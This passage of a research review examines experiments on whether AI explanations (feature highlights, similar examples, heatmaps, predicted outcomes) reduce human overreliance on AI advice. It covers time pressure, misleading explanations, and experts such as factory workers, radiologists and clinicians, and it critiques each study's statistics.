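- the bonus only for a correct answer within 30 seconds

The threat of a loss made people spend 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer on the advice, but it didn't make their reliance more appropriate. RSR, the share of correct first answers that people kept after wrong advice, fell by 6% with the prediction alone, fell by 8% with written reasons, and held steady with highlights. Only the drop with written reasons was significant (p = 0.016 after correction for multiple tests).

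Haduong and Smith did not test whether the change differed between the three explanation groups, so their results do not establish that highlights protect people from this kind of pressure. In each condition, each person also saw only four wrong recommendations, and first answers were right only about half the time, so each person had about two chances to keep a correct answer against wrong advice.

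The condition without added pressure nearly repeats the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, with the same task and a similar interface. In that experiment, highlights seemed to raise RAIR, the share of wrong first answers that people corrected after good advice. In this condition, RAIR was lower with highlights than without, though not significantly, which makes the earlier borderline gain less convincing.

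### Time pressure

Time spent checking the AI matters more under a deadline, so the cost-benefit account predicts more overreliance. In Haduong and Smith's experiment, the 30-second limit significantly lowered both RSR and RAIR among people who saw written reasons. Haduong and Smith attribute this to heavier reliance on the AI, but that should have raised RAIR. The fall in both ratios looks more like people got worse at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. They averaged only 20 seconds per review, so they rushed more than the limit required.

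Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, found a clearer rise in overreliance. Participants recruited on Prolific solved logic puzzles in which they chose medicines for sick aliens. A simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a working but inferior one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. On-screen timers, which included a recommended limit of 60 seconds per alien, created the time pressure. The study varied time pressure and when the advice appeared, but not whether people saw an explanation. Every recommendation came with one that was easy to verify.

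In the second experiment, with 316 people, time pressure raised overreliance from 41% to 59% when the advice appeared with the puzzle (p = 0.008). When people had to answer before seeing the advice, the increase from 36% to 44% was not clear. The first experiment, with 159 people, found no significant rise when the advice came with the puzzle (51% to 56%, p = 0.13), but the same people worked with and without timers and tended to keep their faster pace after the timers were removed. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a pathology experiment, also found slightly greater reliance under time pressure (0.55 against 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1).

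Swaroop and colleagues counted recommendations of inferior medicines as errors when they measured overreliance. The explanation named a symptom that led to the recommended medicine, so it could help people confirm that the medicine would work but not that it was the best one. People therefore could not use the explanation to detect about half of the errors.

More overreliance did not necessarily leave people worse off in this experiment. When the advice came with the puzzle, time pressure cut the average time from 76 to 41 seconds, while the accuracy score fell only from 0.77 to 0.74. Among people without AI, accuracy fell from 0.66 to 0.51. Because the experiment had no prediction-only condition, it can't show whether the explanations limited overreliance under time pressure or added to it. Swaroop and colleagues list that comparison as future work.

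## Whether the type of explanation decides the outcome

The explanations in the alien-medicine puzzles couldn't show people that a better medicine existed. Other types of explanation leave out different information, so some might help people catch errors that others don't. Haag found no significant difference in accuracy between types, but experiments that compare them directly give more detail.

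### One loan explained five ways

In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) gave participants six facts about each loan. In an invented example, a borrower who earns $4,000 a month and has a credit score of 690 wants $12,000 for 36 months at 12% interest, which makes the monthly payment about $399. An AI recommends making the loan, but the borrower will default.

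| Type | What the reader might see | An error it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Feature-based | Points for and against this loan: credit score +30, income +15, loan amount −10 | The AI counts something in the wrong direction, such as treating a higher monthly payment as a point in favour |
| Example-based | The two most similar past loans. The AI recommended both, and both borrowers defaulted | The AI tends to be wrong about loans like this one |
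| Counterfactual | With a credit score of 685, the AI would have recommended refusal | The recommendation depends on a trivial difference |
| Whole-model | Weights across all loans: credit score 60%, income 25%, interest rate 15%, loan amount 0% | The AI always ignores something important |
| Predicted outcome | Expected profit: $900 from lending, $0 from refusing | The figure is impossible, for example because it exceeds the $2,350 or so of interest due |

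A local explanation covers a single recommendation, while a global explanation covers the whole model. The highlighted words in the hotel-review experiments were local explanations, and the visible formula in the apartment-price experiments was a global one.

Only the example-based explanation in the table contains information from outside the model, namely what earlier borrowers did. The others come from the model itself, so if the model is wrong about this borrower, its feature scores and predicted profit will usually reflect the same error. The whole-model explanation is the same for every applicant, so a reader would have to work out which applicants its flaws affect.

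### Similar cases, with and without the AI's mistakes

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) compared feature-based explanations with example-based ones. Most of the 26 participants were highly educated and had experience with machine learning. Half predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other half sorted biographies into the five professions that Zhang and colleagues later used. The AI was a real classifier for each task. The researchers chose 16 cases for each participant, and the AI was wrong on six of them.

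Participants first answered all 16 cases alone. They then saw the same cases with the AI's recommendations and described their thinking aloud. Eight cases came with feature-based explanations and eight with example-based ones. Each example-based explanation showed the two most similar cases in the AI's training data, with the AI's answer and the correct answer for each. The percentages below come from the counts Chen and colleagues published.

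| | Features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Income: acceptance of correct recommendations | 86% | 91% |
| Income: acceptance of wrong recommendations | 82% | 62% |
| Biographies: acceptance of correct recommendations | 89% | 85% |
| Biographies: correct answers when the AI was wrong | 23% | 49% |

On the income task, participants barely distinguished correct recommendations from wrong ones when they saw feature-based explanations, and did much better with example-based explanations. But each figure for wrong recommendations comes from only 39 decisions by 13 people, and Chen and colleagues describe their statistics as exploratory.

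The study also had no condition in which people saw the AI's prediction without an explanation. When the AI was wrong, people who saw feature-based explanations were less accurate than they had been without the AI, by 23 percentage points on income (p = 0.09) and 24 on biographies (p < 0.01). Those who saw example-based explanations did about as well as they had without it. AI help with feature-based explanations misled people, but the prediction alone might have misled them just as much.

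The recordings suggest why the two types differed. Participants overrode the AI when they had a strong view of their own, when they disagreed with its use of a feature, or when they saw signs that it was unreliable. One participant ignored its prediction for a truck driver because he believed truck drivers can earn a lot. Highlights seem to have interfered with people's own views. One participant complained that highlights made them "think less", and another scanned the coloured words instead of reading the whole text. With examples, people could more easily form an opinion of the case first.

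Disagreeing with a feature didn't always help. Some participants rejected correct advice because the AI had given a feature slightly more or less weight than they would have. Participants' preferences also didn't reliably predict what helped them. Of the 11 who preferred features, seven did better with examples.

Most of the advantage of examples seems to come from the signs that the AI was unreliable. In 23 of the 78 decisions where people had examples and the AI was wrong, it had also been wrong about both of the similar cases. Participants answered 20 of those 23 correctly. They answered only 14 of the other 55 correctly, or 25%, which is close to the 21% they got right with features. The AI had never been wrong about both similar cases when its recommendation was right. The 23 decisions may have been easier for some other reason, but the pattern suggests that seeing the AI's earlier mistakes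 helped more than seeing examples as such.

This would help explain why Wang and Yin (2021) got a different result. *Are Explanations Helpful?* compared explanation types on tasks of varying familiarity to participants, and found no sign that example-based explanations led to better decisions than feature-based ones. According to Chen and colleagues, Wang and Yin used only examples that the AI had classified correctly, so participants had no chance to see it fail on a similar case.

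Later papers disagree about what Wang and Yin's study found for feature-based explanations. Chen and colleagues list the study among those in which these explanations increased overreliance. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* cites it as evidence that they helped people accept correct predictions and reject wrong ones. Both descriptions could be accurate if the result depended on how familiar the task was, but neither paper discusses that.

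*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* also reports its own experiment, with 274 people from Mechanical Turk and an Australian university. They identified birds in 12 photographs, saw advice from an image classifier that was right on seven of them, and could then change their answers. The researchers used people's first answers to calculate RAIR and RSR. One group saw only the classifier's prediction. The other three also saw either a heatmap of the important parts of the photograph, two similar training photographs, or those two photographs with heatmaps on them.

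| Shown with the prediction | Changed a wrong answer after correct advice (RAIR) | Gave up a correct answer after wrong advice (1 − RSR) | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% | 11% | 66.9% |
| Heatmap | 33% | 16% | 65.5% |
| Similar photographs | 49% | 21% | 65.4% |
| Similar photographs with heatmaps | 50% | 27% | 63.4% |

The two groups shown similar photographs as examples gave up correct answers significantly more often than the prediction-only group (95% interval for the difference, 1 to 25 points), and took up correct advice significantly more often than the heatmap group. This is close to the pattern that Bansal and colleagues described for highlights. Calculated from the group averages, d′ was about 1.0 with the prediction alone, 0.8 with similar photographs and 0.5 with heatmaps, so neither type of explanation appears to have improved discrimination.

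The researchers chose their comparisons after collecting the data, so the result needs confirming. Each person also had only about three correct answers that wrong advice could have led them to change.

These photographs had no labels, unlike the examples in Chen and colleagues' study. Participants could see that the bird resembled two others, but not what species those were or whether the AI had identified them correctly. A close resemblance may have made the AI's answer look well supported.

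A second task, in which participants guessed the AI's answer from the explanation alone, suggests that people can predict what an AI will answer without being able to tell whether it is right. When the AI was wrong and the explanation was of high quality, groups shown similar photographs correctly guessed its answer 34 percentage points more often than the heatmap group. Yet these groups gave up the most correct answers in the main task.

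### Explaining one recommendation or the whole model

Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, compared feature-based explanations of single recommendations with what they call model-centric explanations, such as rules or summaries of the AI's general behaviour. They reanalysed two of their earlier experiments, in which 146 people judged loan applications and 96 judged job applications. The recommendations came from real classifiers and always included a confidence level. The reanalysis has no prediction-only condition, so it can only compare the two types of explanation.

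When the AI was right, feature-based explanations increased acceptance (p = 0.03). The fitted model estimated that people accepted 59% of low-confidence recommendations with feature-based explanations and 49% with model-centric ones. For high-confidence recommendations, the estimates were 81% and 73%. The AI's stated confidence therefore affected acceptance more than the type of explanation did.

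The evidence on overreliance is thinner. It comes from 133 decisions in which the AI was wrong and reported low confidence. Participants had also taken a test of need for cognition, a personality measure of how motivated someone is to think hard. Feature-based explanations seemed to lower overreliance among low scorers and raise it among high scorers. The difference between the two groups was barely significant (p = 0.041), and the reduction among low scorers wasn't significant on its own (p = 0.10).

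The size of the effect is also unclear. Cau and Spano report that overreliance among low scorers was about 28% with a model-centric explanation and 11% with features, but their published coefficients imply 81% and 62% for the same people on the hiring task. They don't report whether either type reduced overreliance for participants as a whole, so the higher acceptance of correct advice could just mean that participants were more willing to accept any advice.

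Predicted outcomes may have that effect. In the pilot study by Jakubik and colleagues, 121 people from Prolific judged 12 loan applications with recommendations from a real model, which was right on eight. One group saw only the recommendation, and another also saw the predicted profit or loss from lending and from refusing. A third group saw importance scores for the six facts about the loan. The paper calls these scores feature-based, although they described the whole model and didn't change from loan to loan.

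People who saw predicted outcomes accepted more recommendations than either of the other groups, especially when the recommendations were wrong. They also tended to be worse at telling right advice from wrong. This is plausible because the AI recommends whichever option has the better predicted outcome, so the predictions people see always support its recommendation, even when the recommendation is wrong. But Jakubik and colleagues are right to call the findings preliminary, because each group had only about 40 people and each person saw only four wrong recommendations.

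### Correct advice with a wrong explanation

As Fok and Weld pointed out, an AI can be right for a bad reason, so the quality of an explanation and the correctness of the advice need separate tests. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024), in *Don't be Fooled*, kept the advice correct and varied the explanation. They asked 160 people from Prolific to classify buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. The advice came from GPT-4o, which the researchers prompted to write explanations that either fitted its answer or didn't.

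Participants classified six buildings alone, then 12 with whatever help their group received, and finally another six alone.

| Group (40 people each) | Accuracy on the 12 buildings | Accuracy alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60.8% | 51.3% |
| Recommendation only | 87.9% | 65.4% |
| Recommendation and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Recommendation and wrong explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% |

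Since the advice was always right, every error by someone with AI help was underreliance. People given wrong explanations rejected 14% of the correct advice, compared with 7.5% for people given correct explanations (p = 0.021). The wrong-explanation group did not reject significantly more than the recommendation-only group (p = 0.293). There was no wrong advice to accept, so the rejections can't be a sign of overreliance, which is how Spitzer and colleagues interpret them.

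They also conclude, on weak evidence, that wrong explanations damage people's later ability to do the task alone. People who had seen wrong explanations did nine points worse afterwards than those who had seen correct ones, but the p-value was 0.085, which counts as significant only because the researchers used a threshold of 0.1. Compared with people who had seen the recommendation alone, the difference was two points and could easily be chance. A range calculated from the published test shows that the data are compatible with anything from about 13 points worse to nine points better.

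The harm is clearer in people's written descriptions of each architectural style. A language model scored these at 54.6% on average after wrong explanations and 62.4% after recommendations alone (p = 0.046). People may have picked up some false ideas about architecture without becoming measurably worse at recognising the styles.

Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues, in *Explanations considered harmful* (2024), found a larger effect on the use of correct advice. They gave 19 logic puzzles to 22 master's students in AI, along with a simulated version of ChatGPT that answered 13 of the puzzles correctly. Six of the correct answers came with misleading explanations. In one puzzle, the AI correctly chose "flowers" as the odd word out but explained that the other words were colours, when they were names of flowers.

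Students did much worse on puzzles where correct advice came with a misleading explanation than on those where it came with a good one (p < 0.001). When a score from each set was compared, the score from the puzzles with good explanations was higher about 79% of the time. Each explanation was tied to a particular puzzle, so differences between the puzzles could have caused some of the gap, though Cabitza and colleagues reply that the puzzles with misleading explanations were actually easier. Nobody saw the recommendations without explanations, so the experiment can't show whether misleading explanations lowered scores, good ones raised them, or both.

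The researchers also report that the explanations harmed weaker students more, but they identified weaker students by their accuracy in the same experiment. If the explanations misled a student, that student was therefore more likely to count as weak.

In both experiments, participants must have paid some attention to the content of the explanations, or wrong ones would have worked as well as correct ones. Whether this attention is useful depends on how often bad explanations accompany bad advice.

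Suppose there are two possible answers and the AI is right 80% of the time. Right advice is then four times as common as wrong advice, so rejecting every recommendation that has a bad explanation improves accuracy only if wrong advice is more than four times as likely as right advice to come with a bad explanation. The warning sign in the study by Chen and colleagues, that the AI had failed on both similar cases, easily meets this condition because it appeared in 29% of decisions with wrong advice and in none with right advice. In the logic puzzles, misleading explanations came with six right answers and six wrong ones, so a student who spotted one still had an even chance that the answer was right.

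### Trust and responsibility

An explanation could also help people judge advice while making them too trusting. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues looked for both effects among 200 people who classified prices online with an AI's help. Participants were randomly assigned to see feature-based explanations or only the recommendations. The main outcome was how often people abandoned a correct first answer for wrong advice.

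They found that explanations made the AI seem more transparent. Greater perceived transparency was directly associated with fewer of these harmful switches. But perceived transparency was also associated with more trust in the AI's competence and a stronger feeling that the AI was responsible for the decision, and both of those were associated with more harmful switches. These opposing effects did not appear when the advice was correct.

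This could explain the mixed results elsewhere, because the balance between the two effects could differ between tasks. However, the evidence comes from a mediation analysis, which splits an association into paths through other variables. Random assignment made the groups comparable, so a difference in harmful switches between them would show the effect of explanations. But perceived transparency, trust and responsibility were participants' own ratings and were not randomly assigned. People who find a task difficult may both trust the AI more and follow it more, even if trust has no effect on what they do.

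Such an analysis can even produce two opposing effects when neither exists. Suppose explanations raise trust ratings by 0.5 standard deviations but don't change harmful switching. Suppose also that, because of how difficult people find the task, each extra standard deviation of trust is associated with 0.4 standard deviations more switching. Multiplying these numbers gives an estimated increase in switching of 0.2 standard deviations through trust. Because the total effect is zero, the estimated direct effect must be −0.2.

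Matschak and colleagues may still be right about trust and responsibility. Researchers could test this by randomly varying each factor separately, for example by telling some participants that they will have to justify their decisions and others that the AI's developer will have to do so.

### Whether any type's advantage has been repeated

Examples have the strongest evidence of a repeated advantage, but only if quite different displays are treated as the same type. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people accepted fewer wrong predictions when shown typical examples of each category than when shown features. Those participants also had to rate how similar the examples were to the case, which may have made them look more carefully. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* mentions an image-classification study by Humer and colleagues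 in which examples helped people identify wrong advice and features didn't. Two other studies didn't find this advantage. In the bird experiment, similar photographs made people give up more correct answers, and a clinical study by Du and colleagues found no significant difference in acceptance between features and examples.

The record for feature explanations is no better. In the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, highlights seemed to help people take up correct advice, but Haduong and Smith's near-repeat and the bird experiment both suggested the opposite. For counterfactuals, Cau and Spano cite their earlier loan experiment, where accuracy improved only when the AI was right, so the improvement has no bearing on overreliance. For whole-model explanations, the most repeated result is that showing people the apartment-price formula did harm, and every repeat came from the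 original team.

No type of explanation in these experiments has shown the same advantage over a bare recommendation in two independent studies. The categories may be too broad for consistent results, since "examples" can mean cases that reveal the AI's mistakes or cases that hide them. A more informative experiment would randomly assign people to three groups. Two groups would see the same cases, similar to the one being decided, but only one group would see which of them the AI got wrong. The third would see only a sentence stating how many of those cases the AI got wrong. If the sentence reduced overreliance as much as the cases with visible errors did, the benefit would come from a warning about reliability, which designers could give without explaining the recommendation.

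## Whether experts are less misled than lay people

Most experiments so far have tested lay people, who may not know enough about a task to notice that an explanation makes no sense. Experts should do better. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) expected specialists to compare an explanation with what they know about the task, follow the AI when its reasons are sound, and overrule it when they aren't.

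The opposing worry is that experts may stop looking closely once an AI has been right often enough, because they make the same kind of decision many times a day, often in a hurry. Their knowledge wouldn't protect them then, since they wouldn't be using it.

The word "expert" also has several meanings. Task expertise is skill at the decision itself, such as reading an X-ray. Knowledge of AI includes knowing how a classifier typically goes wrong. Professional status is having a job title that entitles someone to make the decision. A hospital doctor may have the status to diagnose pneumonia but little training in reading X-rays and none in machine learning. Familiarity with a task, which Wang and Yin varied, is a weaker form of expertise than any of these.

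### Factory workers and radiologists

Senoner and colleagues ran two preregistered experiments that provide the strongest evidence that explanations help experts. In the first, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland inspected photographs of 200 circuit boards, 28 of them defective. The workers had 13.8 years of experience on average and knew the products. In the second, 113 radiologists in the United States, with an average of 13.5 years in the job, looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed lesions.

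A real AI gave each image a score from 0 to 100, and participants knew that a score below 90 meant a likely defect or lesion. The researchers randomly assigned them to see the score alone or the score with a heatmap. The heatmap marked suspected defects on the circuit boards and the regions that most influenced the AI's score on the X-rays. The score gave the comparison group a rough measure of the AI's confidence, much like the confidence scores in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues.

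Balanced accuracy, the main outcome, is the average of the share of faulty items that people catch and the share of sound items that they pass. The last three rows of the table are calculated from the published averages.

| | Workers, score only | Workers, heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
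| Correct advice accepted | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong advice overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Overreliance | 13.6% | 3.1% | 42.3% | 49.2% |
| d′ | 2.6 | 4.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| c | −0.21 | −0.17 | −0.20 | −0.45 |

With heatmaps, balanced accuracy rose by 7.7 percentage points among the factory workers (95% interval 3.3 to 12.0) and by 4.7 among the radiologists (1.1 to 8.3). Neither group took longer. But the two experiments gave different results when the AI's advice was wrong.

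The factory workers became much better at telling right advice from wrong. They accepted more of the correct advice and less of the wrong advice (one-sided p = 0.007 for wrong advice), so d′ rose sharply while c hardly changed. This is the clearest evidence in the record that an explanation from a real AI can reduce overreliance among people doing their own job.

The radiologists' results are closer to the pattern Bansal and colleagues described. With heatmaps, they accepted more correct advice and more wrong advice, and most of the change was in c. Senoner and colleagues report no significance test for the increase in accepted wrong advice, so it may be due to chance. In their discussion, they attribute the benefit of heatmaps partly to experts overruling the AI more often when it was wrong. That holds for the factory workers but not for the radiologists, who overruled wrong advice slightly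 less often with heatmaps.

#### Five mistakes in each experiment

All the figures on wrong advice come from very few AI errors. The AI's published accuracy implies that it made five mistakes in each experiment, missing two defects or lesions and raising three false alarms. In the factory experiment, the percentages match workers accepting wrong advice 15 times out of 110 without heatmaps and four times out of 130 with them.

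By the same arithmetic, the factory workers' main problem was underreliance. Without heatmaps, the average worker wrongly overruled the AI on about 13 of the 195 boards it had judged correctly, and wrongly accepted its judgement on fewer than one of the other five. Heatmaps cut the number of boards on which workers wrongly overruled the AI to about three. They also reduced overreliance, but nearly all of the extra correct decisions came from less underreliance.

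Among the radiologists, the gain in balanced accuracy came entirely from the healthy X-rays. The published averages imply that they reported a lesion on 32% of healthy X-rays without heatmaps and 23% with heatmaps. Senoner and colleagues suggest that radiologists are cautious because missing a lesion is worse than wrongly suspecting one. Some of the false alarms counted as accepted from the AI may therefore have been the radiologists' own. Nobody judged the X-rays without AI, so the experiment can't separate the AI's influence from the radiologists' own suspicions.

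### Why a missing component is easy to check

A heatmap lets a worker check one place on a circuit board instead of searching the whole board. If the AI flags a component as possibly missing, the worker can see whether it is there. Senoner and colleagues report in their preprint that workers in both groups also had a picture of a faultless board for comparison. Under Fok and Weld's verification argument, an explanation should help in this situation.

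The workers with heatmaps accepted so little wrong advice that they must have found at least 92% of the defects the AI had missed. It is less obvious how the heatmaps could have helped with these defects, but perhaps they marked any departure from a normal board and so could show a suspicious spot even when the overall score stayed above 90.

A heatmap on an X-ray also shows the radiologist where to look. This helps with the search, since lung lesions are often small and easy to overlook, but the radiologist still has to judge whether a faint shadow is a lesion, and the heatmap may not help much with that. This may be why heatmaps improved discrimination so much more in the factory, but it is only a plausible guess, because the experiments also differed in the AI's accuracy, the setting and the participants.

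The factory result also counts against the strongest form of the worry about routine. Workers had about ten seconds per board and used only five on average, yet they rejected nearly all the wrong advice when they had heatmaps. However, the preprint notes that 14% of the images showed a defect or lesion, more than these experts would normally see. People who rarely find anything may look less carefully, and a 35-minute experiment can't show how experts behave after months with the same system.

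### Clinical decisions with less to see

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, asked 220 clinicians in the United States, 89% of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for patients described in short vignettes. Clinicians making this choice have no visible defect to check. The AI recommendations were simulated. Each clinician saw five cases without AI, eight with a correct recommendation and four with a wrong one.

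Five specialists in psychiatric drugs had rated each antidepressant for each patient as a poor choice (0), a fair one (0.5) or the best (1). The outcome was the rating of the drug that the clinician chose. The AI's recommendation came with no explanation or with one of three kinds:

- an empty explanation, which stated only that recommendations were based on the patient's diagnostic codes
- four features of the patient's history that had contributed to the recommendation
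- relevant prescribing rules, such as favouring a sedating drug for someone with insomnia

| What clinicians saw | Average score (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| No AI | 0.357 (0.333 to 0.381) |
| Wrong recommendation, no explanation | 0.298 (0.250 to 0.345) |
| Wrong recommendation, empty explanation | 0.311 (0.262 to 0.359) |
| Wrong recommendation, patient features | 0.262 (0.214 to 0.310) |
| Wrong recommendation, prescribing rules | 0.327 (0.277 to 0.376) |

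Jacobs and colleagues conclude that explanations don't solve overreliance and can make it worse, but their data don't establish that explanations make it worse. Scores with a wrong recommendation and patient features were significantly lower than scores with no AI (p = 0.004), but that comparison can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the recommendation. Scores with the features were not significantly lower than scores with a wrong recommendation alone. The intervals suggest that adding the features could have done anything from lowering the score by about 0.10 to raising it by about 0.03.

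The score also measures the quality of the clinician's choice, not whether they accepted the AI's advice, since a clinician could reject the AI's drug and pick another poor one. With that caveat, the empty explanation gives a small test of whether experts defer to an explanation regardless of its content. If they did, wrong advice should have harmed their choices more with the empty explanation than without it, but on average it harmed them slightly less.

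Correct advice made almost no difference either. It raised the average score from 0.357 to 0.384, which was not a significant change. Following the AI on every case would have scored 0.667. These clinicians left far more good advice unused than lay people usually do. This may be partly because they disagreed with the specialists about what counted as a good choice, which a patient's history can't settle.

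#### An AI with an obvious bias

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave explanations a better chance to expose an AI mistake. They randomised 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. The clinicians saw each patient's symptoms, test results and chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused the respiratory failure.

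Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with a standard model and three with a deliberately biased model. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Of the clinicians, 231 saw only the predictions and 226 also saw heatmaps of the parts of the X-ray that the model had used.

| | Change in accuracy from the 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model, prediction only | +2.9 points |
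| Standard model, with heatmap | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 points |
| Biased model, with heatmap | −9.1 points |

With the biased models, clinicians who saw heatmaps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who didn't, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. Even a 7.2-point gain would leave them several points less accurate than they were without AI, so the experiment is good evidence that the heatmaps didn't undo the harm from the biased models. It gives no support to the claim that explanations mislead clinicians further, and the bottom of the interval makes much additional harm unlikely.

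The failure is striking because the heatmaps gave clinicians reason to doubt the models. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the biased models highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as bone density, yet some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. Fok and Weld had named almost exactly this kind of explanation as one that should raise concern.

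A heatmap like this gives clinicians reason to distrust the model's reasoning, but it doesn't show what is wrong with the patient. A clinician who notices the problem still has to diagnose the patient from the rest of the case, whereas a factory worker who sees an intact component already has the answer. Clinicians also have to know what a highlighted bone means. Sarah Jabbour, the study's first author, similarly says that to use a heatmap, clinicians must understand both its content and what it is meant to communicate.

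#### More recent clinical evidence

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans alone, then with an AI's prediction, and then with a heatmap as well. Their accuracy was 82.5%, 87.7% and 88.5%, respectively. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant, and practice could explain it because the heatmap always came last. The accuracy figures also don't show how the neurosurgeons did when the AI was wrong.

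*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026) bears more directly on checking. It reports interviews with users of an AI that assessed a cancer's stage, or how far it had spread. One kind of explanation let users check individual lesions on the scan for errors, but not how the AI had got from the lesions to a stage. Another kind won the most trust because it resembled clinical reasoning. The interviews did not measure whether users accepted wrong advice, but they fit the contrast between the factory and the clinic, because experts could check the parts of the AI's work that they could see.

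One measurement suggests that experts trust an AI only slightly more when its explanations resemble their own reasoning. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024) compared the features that clinicians gave as grounds for a diagnosis with those that the AI gave. When a clinician and the AI agreed on the diagnosis, the overlap between their grounds correlated only weakly with the clinician's trust (0.087, 95% interval 0.02 to 0.15). If these clinicians were judging explanations on their content, their trust in the AI barely reflected it. They may still have used the content when they disagreed with the AI's diagnosis, and those cases matter more for overreliance.

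### Experts and novices on the same task

A study of experts alone can't show that expertise made the difference. Comparing separate studies can't show it either, because psychiatrists choosing drugs and crowdworkers classifying reviews also differ in the task, the explanation and the AI. To isolate the effect of expertise, researchers need to give both groups the same cases, with and without explanations, and include some where the AI's advice is wrong.

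Senoner and colleagues come closest. They repeated the circuit-board task with people from Mechanical Turk, expecting that those without domain knowledge couldn't use explanations in the same way. But heatmaps helped them almost as much as they helped the factory workers:

| Gain from heatmaps (95% interval) | Factory workers | Mechanical Turk |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 7.7 points (3.3 to 12.0) | 6.3 points (2.8 to 9.7) |
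| Defects found | 11.0 points (3.6 to 18.4) | 11.3 points (4.8 to 17.7) |

The difference of 1.4 points in balanced accuracy could easily be due to chance. A rough interval runs from 4 points in favour of the lay people to 7 in favour of the workers, so expertise could still matter somewhat. The accuracy results don't directly show whether the groups differed in overreliance. Still, the most natural reading is that the heatmap worked because anyone could check it. Someone who has never worked in a factory can see that a component is missing, particularly with a picture of a good board alongside. So although this is the best evidence that explanations help experts, it is weak evidence that they helped because of the workers' expertise.

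*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) compared 106 radiologists with 117 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often read chest X-rays but have little formal training in doing so. Both groups had the professional status to make such diagnoses, so the comparison separates status from task expertise unusually well.

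Participants reviewed eight cases, and the analysis included six of them. A radiologist on the team prepared a written finding and a diagnosis for each case, which the researchers attributed either to an AI or to an experienced radiologist. Half the cases also had arrows on the X-ray pointing to the evidence. The arrows raised accuracy by 5.7 points among the non-radiologists (p = 0.042) and by 3.4 among the radiologists (p = 0.120).

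Gaube and colleagues conclude that non-specialists benefit most. However, a rough calculation from the two p-values suggests that the 2.3-point gap between the groups could easily be due to chance. The radiologists also had less room to improve, because they were already right about nine times in ten.

More importantly for overreliance, all the advice was correct. The researchers counted a diagnosis as accurate whenever the doctor agreed with the advice, so higher accuracy here means that doctors accepted the advice more often. The arrows may have helped doctors see the evidence or simply made the advice more convincing. In an earlier experiment with the same cases, physicians often failed to reject wrong advice, and Gaube and colleagues expect that the physicians in their study would have done the same.

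A set of five hiring experiments from 2024 did include wrong advice. The 1,403 participants played recruiters and judged whether 16 applicants met a list of criteria. They worked either without help or with simulated advice that was right 75% of the time. The first experiment tested 370 students, and the second repeated it with 242 human-resources employees. Both groups often failed to reject wrong advice, and the researchers concluded that the two made decisions in similar ways. However, the groups differed only modestly in expertise, since the employees averaged three years in the field, and the fixed criteria left little room for professional judgement.

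Those two experiments had no explanations. The other three did, but only students took part, so the series never tested how explanations affect experts. Two of the three added highlights to the CVs, one with a 60-second limit and one without, and the third used bars to show how well the applicant met each criterion. All-green bars next to a recommendation to reject would have exposed a mistake. None of the explanations significantly changed how well the students did when the advice was wrong.

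| Experiment | Experts and novices on the same task | Explanation against none | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senoner and colleagues, circuit boards | yes, in separate experiments | yes | yes |
| Senoner and colleagues, X-rays | no | yes | yes |
| Jacobs and colleagues | no | yes | yes |
| Jabbour and colleagues | no | yes | yes |
| Gaube and colleagues | yes, radiologists and other physicians | yes | no |
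| Hiring experiments | yes, but without explanations | yes, but only with students | yes |

Only the circuit-board task meets all three conditions, and it is probably also the task where checking the AI required the least expertise. A fair test of the expectation would need to include AI mistakes that specialists can recognise from the explanation but lay people can't.

### Knowing about AI

Skilled professionals can still not know how AI fails. Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% of the clinicians in the study by Jabbour and colleagues did not know that models could be systematically biased. A clinician who doesn't expect a model to use age as a shortcut for pneumonia has less reason to be suspicious when its explanation highlights bones.

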